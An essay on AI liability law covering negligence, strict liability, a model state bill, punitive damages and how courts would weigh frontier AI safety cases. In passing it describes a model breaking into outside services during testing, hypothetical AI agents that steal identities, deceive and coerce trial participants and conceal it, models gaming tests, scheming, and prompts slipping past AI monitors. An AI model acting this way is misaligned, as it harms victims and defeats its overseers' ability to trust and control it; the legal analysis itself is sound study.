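In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil expects courts to treat AI developers the way they treat drivers. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people or whether a lighter car would have done. Similarly, courts would ask whether a developer ran the usual tests, but not whether anyone should have released such a poorly understood model. Weil imagines OpenAI releasing GPT-5, then unreleased, after all the standard training and testing. Someone gets around the safeguards and uses the model to run a massive internet scam. Weil thinks OpenAI would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

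His deeper concern is that nobody knows how to make a very capable model reliably safe. The standard precautions may all be inadequate, and the responsible decision may be to hold the model back until better ones exist. A developer that pays for harm whether or not it took reasonable care has a financial reason to consider waiting and to look for untried precautions.

*The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (Weil, 2024) applies this argument to the May version of the bill. Weil thought the bill's safeguards were valuable, but the state would have had to prove that a developer's protocol failed to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety, which would be extremely hard if no one had yet thought of a better approach. He feared that AI labs would ask which boxes to check so that the Attorney General could not prove a violation, rather than what would make their systems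 safe. Wiener later replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", which moved the bill further from what Weil wanted.

Weil's objection applies to safety cases too, although they are more than checklists. Under a negligence rule, a developer whose safety case would satisfy a jury gains little by reducing the risk further.

Ramakrishnan disputes the claim that courts would not question the decision to release a model. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Jurors usually receive broad instructions about what a reasonably careful person would do, and would have little sympathy for a developer that released a model that was dangerous because nobody could predict its behavior. Ramakrishnan found no AI developer that had argued in its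 defense that courts should not question its decision to release a model. When the family of Adam Raine, a teenager, alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide, OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly and taken reasonable steps to make it safe.

This is a good answer for models that behave outrageously. It is less convincing for a model that helps millions of people but is dangerous in the hands of a few, because such a model is clearly not so harmful that no one should use it. OpenAI's reply in the Raine case is also the kind of defense Weil expects to succeed.

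The two also disagree about causation. Weil thinks plaintiffs will struggle to show that a skipped test would have prevented the injury, because nobody can trace how the model produced its answer. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident then happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it.

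### Whether AI development is abnormally dangerous

According to the most recent *Restatement*, an activity is abnormally dangerous, and so subject to strict liability, if it creates a highly significant and foreseeable risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. Weil argues that training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations meets both conditions, because nobody knows how to make a model safe if it could plausibly cause $500 million in damage, and few companies train models at that scale. Renee Henson's law review article *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* reaches a similar conclusion, partly because AI developers have admitted that they do not know what their technology can do.

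Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, illustrates the argument with an incident from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI tested an advanced model with few safeguards and the model broke into at least four outside services. OpenAI took nearly a week to realize that it was responsible for the breach at Hugging Face. Strict liability would spare judges and juries from deciphering cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care required. But Porcaro concedes that the doctrine has traditionally covered physical harm, while these breaches involved stolen data.

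Another obstacle, as Ramakrishnan points out, is that courts have generally refused to apply the doctrine to people who sell or distribute dangerous things. In a 1985 gun case, Oregon's highest court required the danger to be inherent in the activity, and the danger of selling a gun comes from what the buyer does with it. A developer could make the same argument about a model that criminals misuse. The doctrine seems to fit better when a model escapes during testing and does damage on its own.

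The common usage condition may also become harder to satisfy. Ramakrishnan expects many more developers, including some outside the United States, to build models with dangerous capabilities, which would make it difficult for courts to call the activity uncommon. Courts would also have to decide which capabilities were abnormally dangerous. The ability to carry out a cyberattack on a power grid might qualify, but the ability to find flaws in sophisticated code is a harder case. Judges would probably end up comparing risks with benefits, as they do in negligence cases.

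These are reasons to doubt that judges will adopt strict liability on their own. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that legislatures should act early, because developers will change their behavior only if they expect to be liable.

### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre's organization, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill that any state could adopt. It would settle the doctrinal question by declaring that developing, training and releasing a frontier model is an abnormally dangerous activity. Aguirre's scheme lets a developer avoid strict liability with an approved safety case, but the model bill has no such exception.

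The bill covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and that develop, maintain or control a frontier model. To count as a frontier model, a system must be capable of working in at least two areas of human thought, such as language and planning, and of causing catastrophic harm. The bill also covers related companies with day-to-day authority over how the developer builds, tests or releases its models. It exempts passive investors and businesses that only use, host, resell or build on a model.

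Harm is catastrophic if it includes any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths;
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion in property damage.

The deaths and injuries can come from a single event or add up over twelve months across all of one developer's models, so the bill is broader than the word "catastrophic" suggests. A hundred unconnected suicides in a year could meet the threshold if the victims' families could prove that the developer's chatbots caused them. If there were only 90, the families would still have to prove negligence.

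Larkfield's blackout would qualify because it disrupted critical infrastructure, even though the damage was only $900 million. The hospitals would not need to show that Larkfield cut its outside testing short or ignored a cheap filter. Larkfield could still argue that its model did not cause the blackout or that its contribution was too remote, but not that the model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design.

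If several frontier developers contributed to a model, the injured person could recover full damages from any one of them. That company could ask the others to pay a share in proportion to their contribution to the harm. A developer could not use a contract to pass its liability on to a customer or force injured users into arbitration. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of the bill, explains that developers use such contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that cannot test or fix the underlying model.

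The state's attorney general could also sue for up to $5 million per violation, or with no limit if the harm involved critical infrastructure. Existing negligence and product liability claims would remain available.

Some of the bill's drafting needs work. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run or modify it, would be liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm within five years of release. The general rule for frontier models has neither limit, and the bill doesn't make clear whether the rule for published weights narrows it. The rule for published weights also applies to "high-capability" models, a term the bill never properly defines. If foreseeability did matter, a plaintiff could use a developer's safety documents to show what the developer foresaw.

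### Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence but make it easier to prove when a model has clearly gone wrong. If a chatbot encouraged a teenager to kill himself, his family could probably find evidence of carelessness in the developer's files, but the search would be expensive, and the cost and uncertainty might lead them to settle for less or not sue at all. Independent experts may also be reluctant to testify because they depend on AI companies for access to models.

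Under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a jury may infer carelessness from an accident that ordinarily happens only when someone has been careless. Many states have a similar rule for products that clearly malfunction. Ramakrishnan proposes extending the idea to the behavior of AI models. If the plaintiff showed that the model had malfunctioned, the case could go to the jury, which could find for the plaintiff without expert testimony or any other evidence of breach. In a stronger version, the jury would have to find for the plaintiff on breach unless the developer proved that it had taken reasonable care.

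Courts would need to decide what counts as a malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests they could ask whether the behavior would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it, whether it violated a clear public expectation of safety, or whether it contradicted the developer's specific intentions for the model. They could also leave the term undefined at first, as American courts did with "defect" in the early years of product liability.

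The doctrine would not help a patient harmed by a model's plausible but mistaken diagnosis, because the model has not obviously malfunctioned. The patient would still need evidence of carelessness. The doctrine also would not help a customer defrauded by an AI sales agent, because that loss is purely financial. For such cases, Ramakrishnan separately proposes that courts recognize a duty of care when a model does something that the law would forbid a person to do.

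Rhode Island's SB 358 starts from a similar idea and goes further. Weil (2025), who says he helped design the bill, gives an example in *The Case for AI Liability* of a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent steals people's identities and hides the evidence. Under the bill, the victims could recover from the developer without proving that the developer was careless. They would have to prove that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human did it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended that conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it.

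| Rule | What the injured person must prove | What a safety case can do for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | The developer was careless, and this caused the harm | Help show that it took reasonable care |
| Malfunction doctrine, milder version | The model malfunctioned and caused the harm | Help persuade the jury not to infer carelessness |
| Malfunction doctrine, stronger version | The same | Help the developer prove that it took reasonable care |
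| Rhode Island SB 358 | The model did something that would be a tort for a human, and no user or intermediary intended or could have foreseen it | Provide no defense based on care |
| Future of Life Institute model bill | A frontier model caused catastrophic harm | Provide no defense based on care |

Under the stronger malfunction rule, a safety case could matter more than in an ordinary negligence suit. A developer with no record of why it thought the model was safe would have trouble meeting its burden of proof.

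### Whether strict liability would suppress useful models

Weil argues that strict liability discourages a project only when its expected harm outweighs its expected benefits, and that society should want developers to hesitate in those cases. If AI has benefits that developers cannot charge for, the government can subsidize them.

Ramakrishnan thinks this overlooks how liability affects a model's answers. Suppose a developer has to pay whenever someone uses its model's answers about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine to harm themselves. The developer will train the model to refuse too often, and people who need the information will go without. A general subsidy would not help, because the developer could collect the subsidy and still train the model to refuse. A subsidy for particular answers in particular circumstances would be almost impossible to administer.

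The objection is strong against strict liability for every injury but weaker against a rule limited to catastrophes, because a wrong answer about a medicine rarely hurts more than one person. The model bill partly loses this advantage by adding up deaths over a year. A medical chatbot with many millions of users might contribute to 100 deaths while preventing thousands, and its developer would get no credit under the bill for the lives saved. Limiting the bill to single or closely connected events would remove most of the problem.

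A model that helps criminals break into software may also help many more people repair it, and Ramakrishnan expects such defensive uses to become more important as hacking tools spread. A court applying negligence law could consider these benefits, but under strict liability the developer would pay for the attacks its model assisted, with no reduction for those it helped to stop.

### Harm that no developer could pay for

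A catastrophe could cost more than everything a developer owns. Beyond that point, strict liability gives the developer no financial reason to make a possible disaster smaller, because it would be bankrupt either way. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule may do better because a careful company can still hope to win in court, so its lawyers can tell executives that better testing might save the company.

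Weil accepts that ordinary damages cannot deter such disasters. One of his two remedies is to require developers of potentially dangerous models to buy liability insurance, with a minimum that rises with a model's capabilities. A developer could not release a model unless it found an affordable policy or persuaded investors to supply enough capital to cover the risk. Weil rejects the approach of the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires nuclear operators to buy insurance but caps their liability. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but that no one can write equivalent rules for frontier AI.

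His other remedy is to make developers pay for catastrophes that nearly happened. Courts sometimes award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, to punish and deter. Weil would award them when a model causes a modest harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a disaster. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and conceals this. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each participant would therefore receive $20 million in punitive damages.

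The general formula appears in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. Each plaintiff receives

*S* = *N* × (*C*<sub>P</sub> / *C*<sub>T</sub>) × (*E*<sub>P</sub> / *E*<sub>A</sub>).

*N* is the expected harm that would be too large to compensate, *C*<sub>P</sub> is the plaintiff's own compensation, and *C*<sub>T</sub> is the total compensable harm that the developer's conduct could be expected to cause. *E*<sub>P</sub> measures how closely the catastrophic risk is tied to the plaintiff's kind of injury. It equals 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10 percent. *E*<sub>A</sub> is the average of this measure across all compensable harms. In the drug trial, *N* is $2 billion, each participant suffered one hundredth of the total compensable harm, and *E*<sub>P</sub>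 equals *E*<sub>A</sub>, which gives $20 million.

In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that developers might work hard to prevent small, embarrassing failures while doing little to prevent catastrophes. The last ratio in the formula reduces the incentive to do this by charging them more for injuries that share a cause with the catastrophic risk.

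The proposal faces serious legal barriers. Weil acknowledges that punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and that courts are reluctant to award many times the compensation. The participants in his example would receive 200 times their compensation, while the Supreme Court has suggested that few awards of ten times or more will satisfy due process. A legislature could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, but it could not override a constitutional limit on the size of awards.

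The method also depends on near misses being common. Weil calculates that if there were 1,000 near misses for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages could deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount. If there were only ten, the limit would be ten times that amount, and punitive damages would probably not deter the most extreme risks. He would then consider requiring government approval before release, as the United States does for new drugs.

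### What a safety case would still be used for

If insurance were compulsory, an insurer would have to decide whether to cover a model and what to charge. Weil expects developers to win coverage partly by demonstrating that their systems are safe, and a safety case is a natural way to do that. Suppose a policy would pay $1 billion after a disaster. An insurer that put the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in 100 would need $10 million a year to cover its expected losses. If a safety case persuaded the insurer that the chance was 1 in 1,000, it would need $1 million a year. The insurer could also base the policy's terms on the safety case's scope, for example by requiring a new safety case before the developer connected the model to new tools.

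An insurer would have its own money at stake, so it would read the safety case before release and could refuse coverage if the argument was weak. But it would have no record of past AI catastrophes to use in setting a price, and Weil admits that setting coverage requirements would probably take advances in testing and risk analysis. The model bill does not require insurance, so developers would have this reason to write a good safety case only if they chose to buy coverage. The availability of insurance also affects how much liability is sensible to impose. Abraham and Sharkey (2026) discuss this question in *Untangling AI Liability*, where they argue that different AI harms need different rules.

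A safety case could also affect punitive damages under existing law. As Ramakrishnan notes, evidence of wrongdoing can increase an award even when liability is strict. A developer that honestly investigated a danger and had good reasons to think its safeguards would work could use the safety case to answer a charge of recklessness. But the document would support that charge if it showed that managers released the model knowing the safeguards would fail.

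Under Weil's proposal, the jury would need an estimate of the catastrophic risk when the developer trained or released the model. Weil would base the estimate on what the developer knew or should have known, and suggests using tests of whether the model could cause a particular catastrophe and how likely it would be to do so. A safety case would collect much of this evidence. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, *N* would be $100,000 if the jury accepted a safety case's estimate of one in ten million, and $100 million if it accepted an expert's estimate of one in ten thousand. Strict liability would let the court find the developer liable without judging its safety case, but the jury would have to judge the same evidence when it set the punitive damages.

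## Whether courts can judge a frontier AI safety case

Most of these proposals eventually require a judge or jury to decide how convincing a developer's safety documents are. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that judges and juries arguably lack the technical expertise to decide whether an AI developer took reasonable care. How much this matters depends on what the court has to decide. Perhaps nobody can tell a court how likely a model was to cause a disaster, but courts regularly decide whether a surgeon or an engineer had good enough reasons for a decision, with help from experts who disagree.

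### An inability argument under cross-examination

Suppose the hospitals in the Larkfield example sue for negligence in an American court. Larkfield defends itself with a safety case based on an inability argument, claiming that its model could not mount a serious attack on a power station.

Larkfield's expert explains the argument to the jury. A panel of security specialists had advised the company that criminals would get little use from a model that broke into simulated control software less than 20 percent of the time. In 100 attempts, the model succeeded 17 times. Larkfield added three percentage points for improvements that users might make over the next year, which brought its estimate to the limit but not past it. The simulation also had no staff watching for intruders, so a real power station would be harder to attack. The expert concludes that a careful company could have released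 the model.

The hospitals' lawyer starts with the 20 percent limit, pointing out that criminals can try more than once. If each attempt has a 17 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.83<sup>10</sup>, or about 84 percent. The expert replies that the attempts are not independent, because a model that lacks some skill will keep failing for the same reason, and that a real power station would lock an intruder out after a few tries. The reply is reasonable, but the lawyer can ask whether anyone at Larkfield wrote it down before the release. Buhl and colleagues say that justifying such thresholds is a core challenge for inability arguments, and that the available methods, such as consulting experts, are relatively early-stage.

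The lawyer turns to the testing. With 17 successes in 100 attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 11 to 26 percent, so the true rate could have been above Larkfield's own limit. At the same success rate, Larkfield would have needed around 700 attempts to rule that out. The model may also have performed below its real ability, perhaps because the testers wrote poor prompts. Buhl and colleagues warn that future systems may change their behavior strategically to pass tests. Outside testers might have noticed either problem, but Larkfield cut their work short.

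The allowance for later improvements is the easiest part of the safety case to attack. The criminals connected the model to hacking tools within the year that Larkfield's safety case covered, and the hospitals' expert can show, as the state's did, that such tools raise the model's success rate to 45 percent. Davidson, Denain and colleagues had already found, in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023), that most of the techniques they studied for improving a finished model helped more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Larkfield's expert can answer that nobody has a reliable way to forecast such gains, and Buhl and colleagues list this as an open question. But jurors may think that a company unable to forecast the effect of hacking tools should have measured it, especially after its own engineer raised the problem in a memo.

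A juror does not need to understand neural networks to follow this exchange, and the layout of a safety case helps the lawyer find its weak points. Cross-examination is less useful for finding out how dangerous the model was, or how much testing a careful company would have done. On those questions, the jury would have to rely on the competing experts and on comparisons with other developers, the latter being one of the four considerations in SB 1047.

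### Risks too small for experience to confirm

Larkfield's expert would find it harder to defend an objective like keeping the yearly chance of disaster below one in ten million, as in Buhl and colleagues' sketch.

If such disasters happen at random at a constant rate of λ per year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is *e*<sup>−λ*T*</sup>. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below λ, a developer needs enough years without an event to bring that chance down to 5 percent:

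*T* = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ.

With λ at 10<sup>−7</sup>, *T* is about 30 million years. More users do not shorten the wait, because the limit applies to the deployment as a whole, and even a model with a hundred million users accumulates only one system-year per year. Five years without a disaster would rule out only disaster rates above about 0.6 per year.

Laboratory tests have the same limitation. If a model fails at a dangerous task 300 times in a row, the developer can be 95 percent confident only that its success rate is below 1 percent. If criminals made 1,000 attempts a year, a rate just below that would still allow about ten successes. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) mentions that OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI testing organization, reduced the rate of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10 percent to under 1 percent.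 This is a large improvement, but rates measured in percent cannot by themselves support a claim about a probability of one in ten million.

Aviation has long had this problem, because regulators want catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, which no test program could confirm directly. Engineers often reach such figures by multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards. If three safeguards each fail once in 250 attempts, and they fail independently, all three fail together about once in 15.6 million attempts. But if, once in 1,000 attempts, the same prompt gets past a model's refusals and both AI monitors behind it, all three fail together more than 15,000 times as often as the multiplication suggested. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that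 engineers cannot simply assume that separate versions of a program will fail independently. Developers who use one AI model to monitor another have at least as much reason to doubt that the two will fail independently.

In a negligence suit, the hospitals need to show only that Larkfield was more likely than not careless, and a skipped test may be enough. Neither side has to prove the true risk. But a developer that writes "one in ten million" in its safety case has to explain where the number came from, and it may look worse in court than one that claimed less. A vaguer objective is easier to defend but gives the jury less to check.

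### What judges let experts tell a jury

American judges decide which expert opinions a jury may hear. In federal court, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side calling a qualified expert to show it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed several questions that a judge can ask about the reliability of an expert's method, none of them decisive. The Court extended this approach to engineers and other technical experts in *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999). Some claims in an inability argument do fairly well on these questions, and others do badly.

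| Question from *Daubert* | "The model succeeded in 17 of 100 simulated break-ins" | "The yearly risk of a disaster is below one in ten million" |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone test it? | Yes, with access to the model and the test | Not within any realistic time |
| Have other experts reviewed the method? | Researchers have published similar tests | No published method can establish a number this small |
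| What is the error rate? | Repeated runs can give an estimate | Unknown |
| Do standards control the method? | Few, so developers mostly design their own tests | None |
| Do experts in the field accept it? | Many use such tests but disagree about what they prove | No |

Under *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), a judge may exclude an opinion if the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great. A judge would therefore probably let Larkfield's expert describe the test, the result and the company's reasons for releasing the model, but might not let the expert tell the jury that the risk was below one in ten million.

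The hospitals' experts face the same admissibility standard, and it may hurt the hospitals more because they have the burden of proof. If nobody has a reliable method for estimating how dangerous a model is, a judge may exclude an expert who calls Larkfield's model too dangerous to release. In *Daubert* itself, the Supreme Court sent the case back to an appeals court, which excluded the families' experts, and the families lost. The hospitals would be safer with an expert who concentrated on repeating Larkfield's test and describing what other developers did.

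The safety case itself can reach the jury more easily. The hospitals can introduce it as the company's own statement. Larkfield can use it to show what its managers believed when they released the model, but to prove that the claims in it were true, Larkfield would normally need a witness whom the hospitals could cross-examine. State courts have their own rules. In California, where several frontier developers are based, judges must exclude speculative expert opinions under *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012).

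The leading British case is *Kennedy v Cordia* (2016). Tracey Kennedy, a home carer in Glasgow, slipped on an icy path on her way to a client and hurt her wrist. Her employer, Cordia, had rated the risk of such falls as tolerable in its risk assessments and relied on advising staff to wear suitable shoes. A health and safety consultant testified that other employers provided grips that fit over ordinary shoes. A Scottish appeal court ruled that most of this evidence was inadmissible, but the UK Supreme Court disagreed and found Cordia liable.

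The Supreme Court set out four considerations for expert evidence: whether it will assist the court, whether the witness has the necessary knowledge and experience, whether the witness is impartial, and whether a reliable body of knowledge or experience supports the evidence. An expert on frontier AI would have most trouble with the last two. The case is also a warning to anyone who relies on a written risk assessment, because Cordia had recorded the danger but had not properly considered a cheap precaution.

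### How an Oklahoma jury judged Toyota's software

Juries have already judged disputed evidence about software safety. In September 2007, Jean Bookout was leaving an Oklahoma highway in a 2005 Toyota Camry when, by her account, the car would not slow down. It crashed into an embankment, badly injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. In *Bookout v. Toyota* (2013), Bookout and Schwarz's family blamed the software that controlled the throttle. Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal.

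Toyota could point to a ten-month study by NASA engineers, who reported in 2011 finding no electronic flaw capable of causing dangerous acceleration of this kind. But the plaintiffs' software expert, Michael Barr, had studied Toyota's source code in a secure room for much longer. He testified that a single corrupted bit of memory could stop a task that helped control the throttle, and that the car's backup systems might not catch the failure. He also found more than 80,000 departures from coding rules written for the car industry. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University testified that Toyota had not followed accepted practice for safety-critical software.

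Barr could not prove that memory corruption had happened in Bookout's car, because such a fault might leave no trace. The jury still found Toyota liable and awarded $1.5 million each to Bookout and to Schwarz's family. It also found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard, but the parties settled before the jury could consider punitive damages.

The Toyota case is encouraging for plaintiffs with technically difficult claims. The jurors heard detailed evidence about memory and backup systems, and they reached a verdict despite the lack of direct proof. It is less clear that they judged the evidence well. Juries do not give reasons, so nobody can tell whether these jurors accepted Barr's theory, disliked Toyota's engineering practices or believed the driver. Barr could also examine code that people had written and compare it with published rules, two advantages that an expert on frontier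 AI would lack.

### What jurors learn from the disaster

A jury considers a safety case only after something has gone wrong. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how much this timing matters. They asked some participants to imagine a hearing at which a city had to decide whether to pay for a precaution against flooding. Others read parallel evidence as if at a trial, after the city had not taken the precaution and a flood had damaged a neighbor's property.

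At the hearing, 24 percent of participants thought the city should take the precaution, while 57 percent at the trial thought the city had been negligent not to take it. Trial participants also gave higher estimates of how likely the flood had been. A third group received the trial materials along with a procedure designed to counter hindsight, and 56 percent still found the city negligent.

A safety case written before release may therefore not protect a developer from hindsight. The participants at the trial also had evidence of what the city knew beforehand, and most still found it negligent. A safety case can prove that Larkfield considered hacking tools, but it may not stop jurors from feeling that the attack was bound to happen. But the experiment was much shorter than a real trial, in which Larkfield's lawyers could spend days explaining how things looked before the release.

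Jurors are right to revise their estimate of the risk after a disaster. Suppose that before the release, a juror thought the yearly risk was equally likely to be one in ten million or one in ten thousand. A disaster in the first year is 1,000 times more likely at the higher risk, so after one happens the juror should be nearly certain that the risk was higher than Larkfield claimed. But the juror would be wrong to conclude that Larkfield should have known this at the time.

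Replacing jurors with judges would not remove the problem. In *Inside the Judicial Mind*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) gave federal magistrate judges the facts of a case and told them how an appeal had ended. The judges tended to think they would have predicted the result they had been told.

### What experts dispute about AI safety cases

Buhl and colleagues expected significant disagreement about what counts as an adequate safety case for a frontier model. Experts already disagreed in 2024 about how much assurance existing techniques provide, and Buhl and colleagues thought this disagreement would grow as models improved. They recommended that developers start writing safety cases anyway, but that decision-makers not rely on them until the methods were more robust. A court has less freedom to wait, because once someone sues, it has to rule using whatever methods exist.

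Feakins and colleagues, a University of York group that includes a legal scholar, argue that AI safety cases differ too much from those in the industries that developed the method. In their view, AI developers mostly test a finished model, find no dangerous behavior and argue that it is safe to release. Aircraft engineers also test their engines, but an engine is safe because of decisions they made throughout its design. A plaintiff's lawyer could make the same point by asking what Larkfield did during training to keep its model from learning to attack power stations.

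They also find missing steps in the arguments. In one published template for an inability argument, the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is enough. A judge applying *Joiner* would look for this kind of gap.

Another difficulty is that a developer has to choose which harms its safety case covers. Much work on AI safety cases focuses on catastrophes, and Feakins and colleagues note that some definitions leave out lesser harms, such as the psychological damage a flattering chatbot might do. In other industries, regulations and standards help determine what a system must do to be safe, and a reviewer can check the safety case against them. Frontier AI does not yet have equivalent standards.

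Some of this criticism is aimed at early sketches that were never presented as sufficient. Buhl and colleagues also recommend starting a safety case during development and updating it after release, as Feakins and colleagues partly acknowledge. The York group concedes that many quantitative methods from safety engineering may not work well for systems this uncertain. But a court would review real safety cases, and if those had the same gaps, calling them early work would be a weak defense.

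The criticism also suggests that plaintiffs might find witnesses among safety engineers from aviation or nuclear power, who usually have no close ties to AI companies, unlike many leading AI researchers. Even without being an expert on AI, such an engineer could explain to a jury why an argument was incomplete. The plaintiff would still need someone who could rerun the developer's tests.

### Safety documents in the lawsuits against OpenAI

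The best-known AI lawsuit to use a developer's safety documents is *Raine v. OpenAI*. It involves a model report, a safety framework and a set of rules for how models should behave, but no safety case. Adam Raine's parents sued in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son's suicide. Their lawyers, Edelson PC, filed the *First Amended Complaint* in San Francisco, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025) dates it to October 22. The parents make several allegations in it about the safety documents.

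The family cites the system card that OpenAI published in August 2025 for a later model, GPT-5. It reports that on a test of how models handle requests for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o, the model Adam had used, scored 100 percent with single prompts but 73.5 percent in conversations with several exchanges. The family infers that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single prompts, although it had designed the model for long conversations. They also cite a blog post in which OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions.

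Another concerns OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The family alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to get ahead of a Google event, compressed months of planned testing into a week, and treated its own framework as an afterthought. In June 2026, different lawyers repeated the one-week testing allegation in Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026).

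The family also compares successive versions of OpenAI's published rules for ChatGPT. Until May 2024, according to Edelson PC, OpenAI told the model to refuse requests for self-harm content. In the next version, OpenAI told it to give users in distress a space to feel heard and not to end the conversation. In February 2025, OpenAI moved suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care.

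OpenAI disputes these allegations. The system card is the most interesting of the three documents because the family uses it to ask whether a test matched how people actually use the product, much as the hospitals' lawyer would ask about hacking tools. But OpenAI published the results for longer conversations four months after Adam's death. They are good evidence of how GPT-4o behaved but weaker evidence that a careful company would have run the same test in 2024. The comparison between versions of the rules is easier for a jury to follow, though a mental health expert might defend the change because a flat refusal can also harm someone in crisis.

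The suits are moving slowly. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in early February a judge agreed to coordinate 12 of them and paused them until a trial judge was assigned. The Superior Court of California's order (2026) lists *Raine* among them. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) put the number at about two dozen by late July. The plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, in litigation that could last for years.

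In a related federal case, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, claims that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. In April 2026 a judge declined to halt the suit while state courts considered the mother's death, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count eight suits by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in one week of October. On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* said the families were still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

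Four nonprofits filed a much broader suit on November 12, asking a court to block further development of frontier AI, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports. Their complaint, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), quotes the companies' own warnings against them. These include a warning in Anthropic's filing for its planned share sale that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. The nonprofits argue that the developers have no realistic plan to prevent harm. A developer could answer with its safety documents. A judge might then have to consider whether the company's entire approach to safety was adequate, which is even harder than judging the release of one model.

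The ChatGPT lawsuits will give courts practice with safety documents, but on relatively easy questions. Jurors can read logs of what the model wrote to each person. A safety case for a catastrophic risk depends much more on tests and forecasts of events that have never happened.

### Court-appointed experts and specialist tribunals

A federal judge who distrusts both sides' experts can appoint a neutral one under Rule 706, but judges rarely do. In *Court-Appointed Experts* (1993), a survey for the Federal Judicial Center, Cecil and Willging found that only about a fifth of federal trial judges had ever appointed an expert.

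The best-known example comes from the litigation over silicone breast implants. In 1996, a federal judge appointed four scientists to examine claims that the implants caused immune system diseases. Two years later, they reported that the evidence did not support the claims. They had a large body of research to review, including studies that compared women with and without implants.

A neutral expert in the Larkfield case could rerun the test with hacking tools, which would settle an important factual dispute. Whether 20 percent was a sensible limit would be harder to settle, because the expert would have no agreed standard to apply. Jurors might then give too much weight to one person's opinion because it came from the court's own expert. A panel of a safety engineer and an AI researcher would be better, particularly if the judge made both disclose their financial and professional ties to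 developers and asked them to explain where they disagreed.

Buhl and colleagues raise a similar idea for regulators, who could ask a third party to write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, and could then read it alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities in other industries have considered risk cases and rejected them. In a lawsuit, the plaintiff's expert already argues that the system is dangerous, if the plaintiff can afford an expert and the expert can get access to the model.

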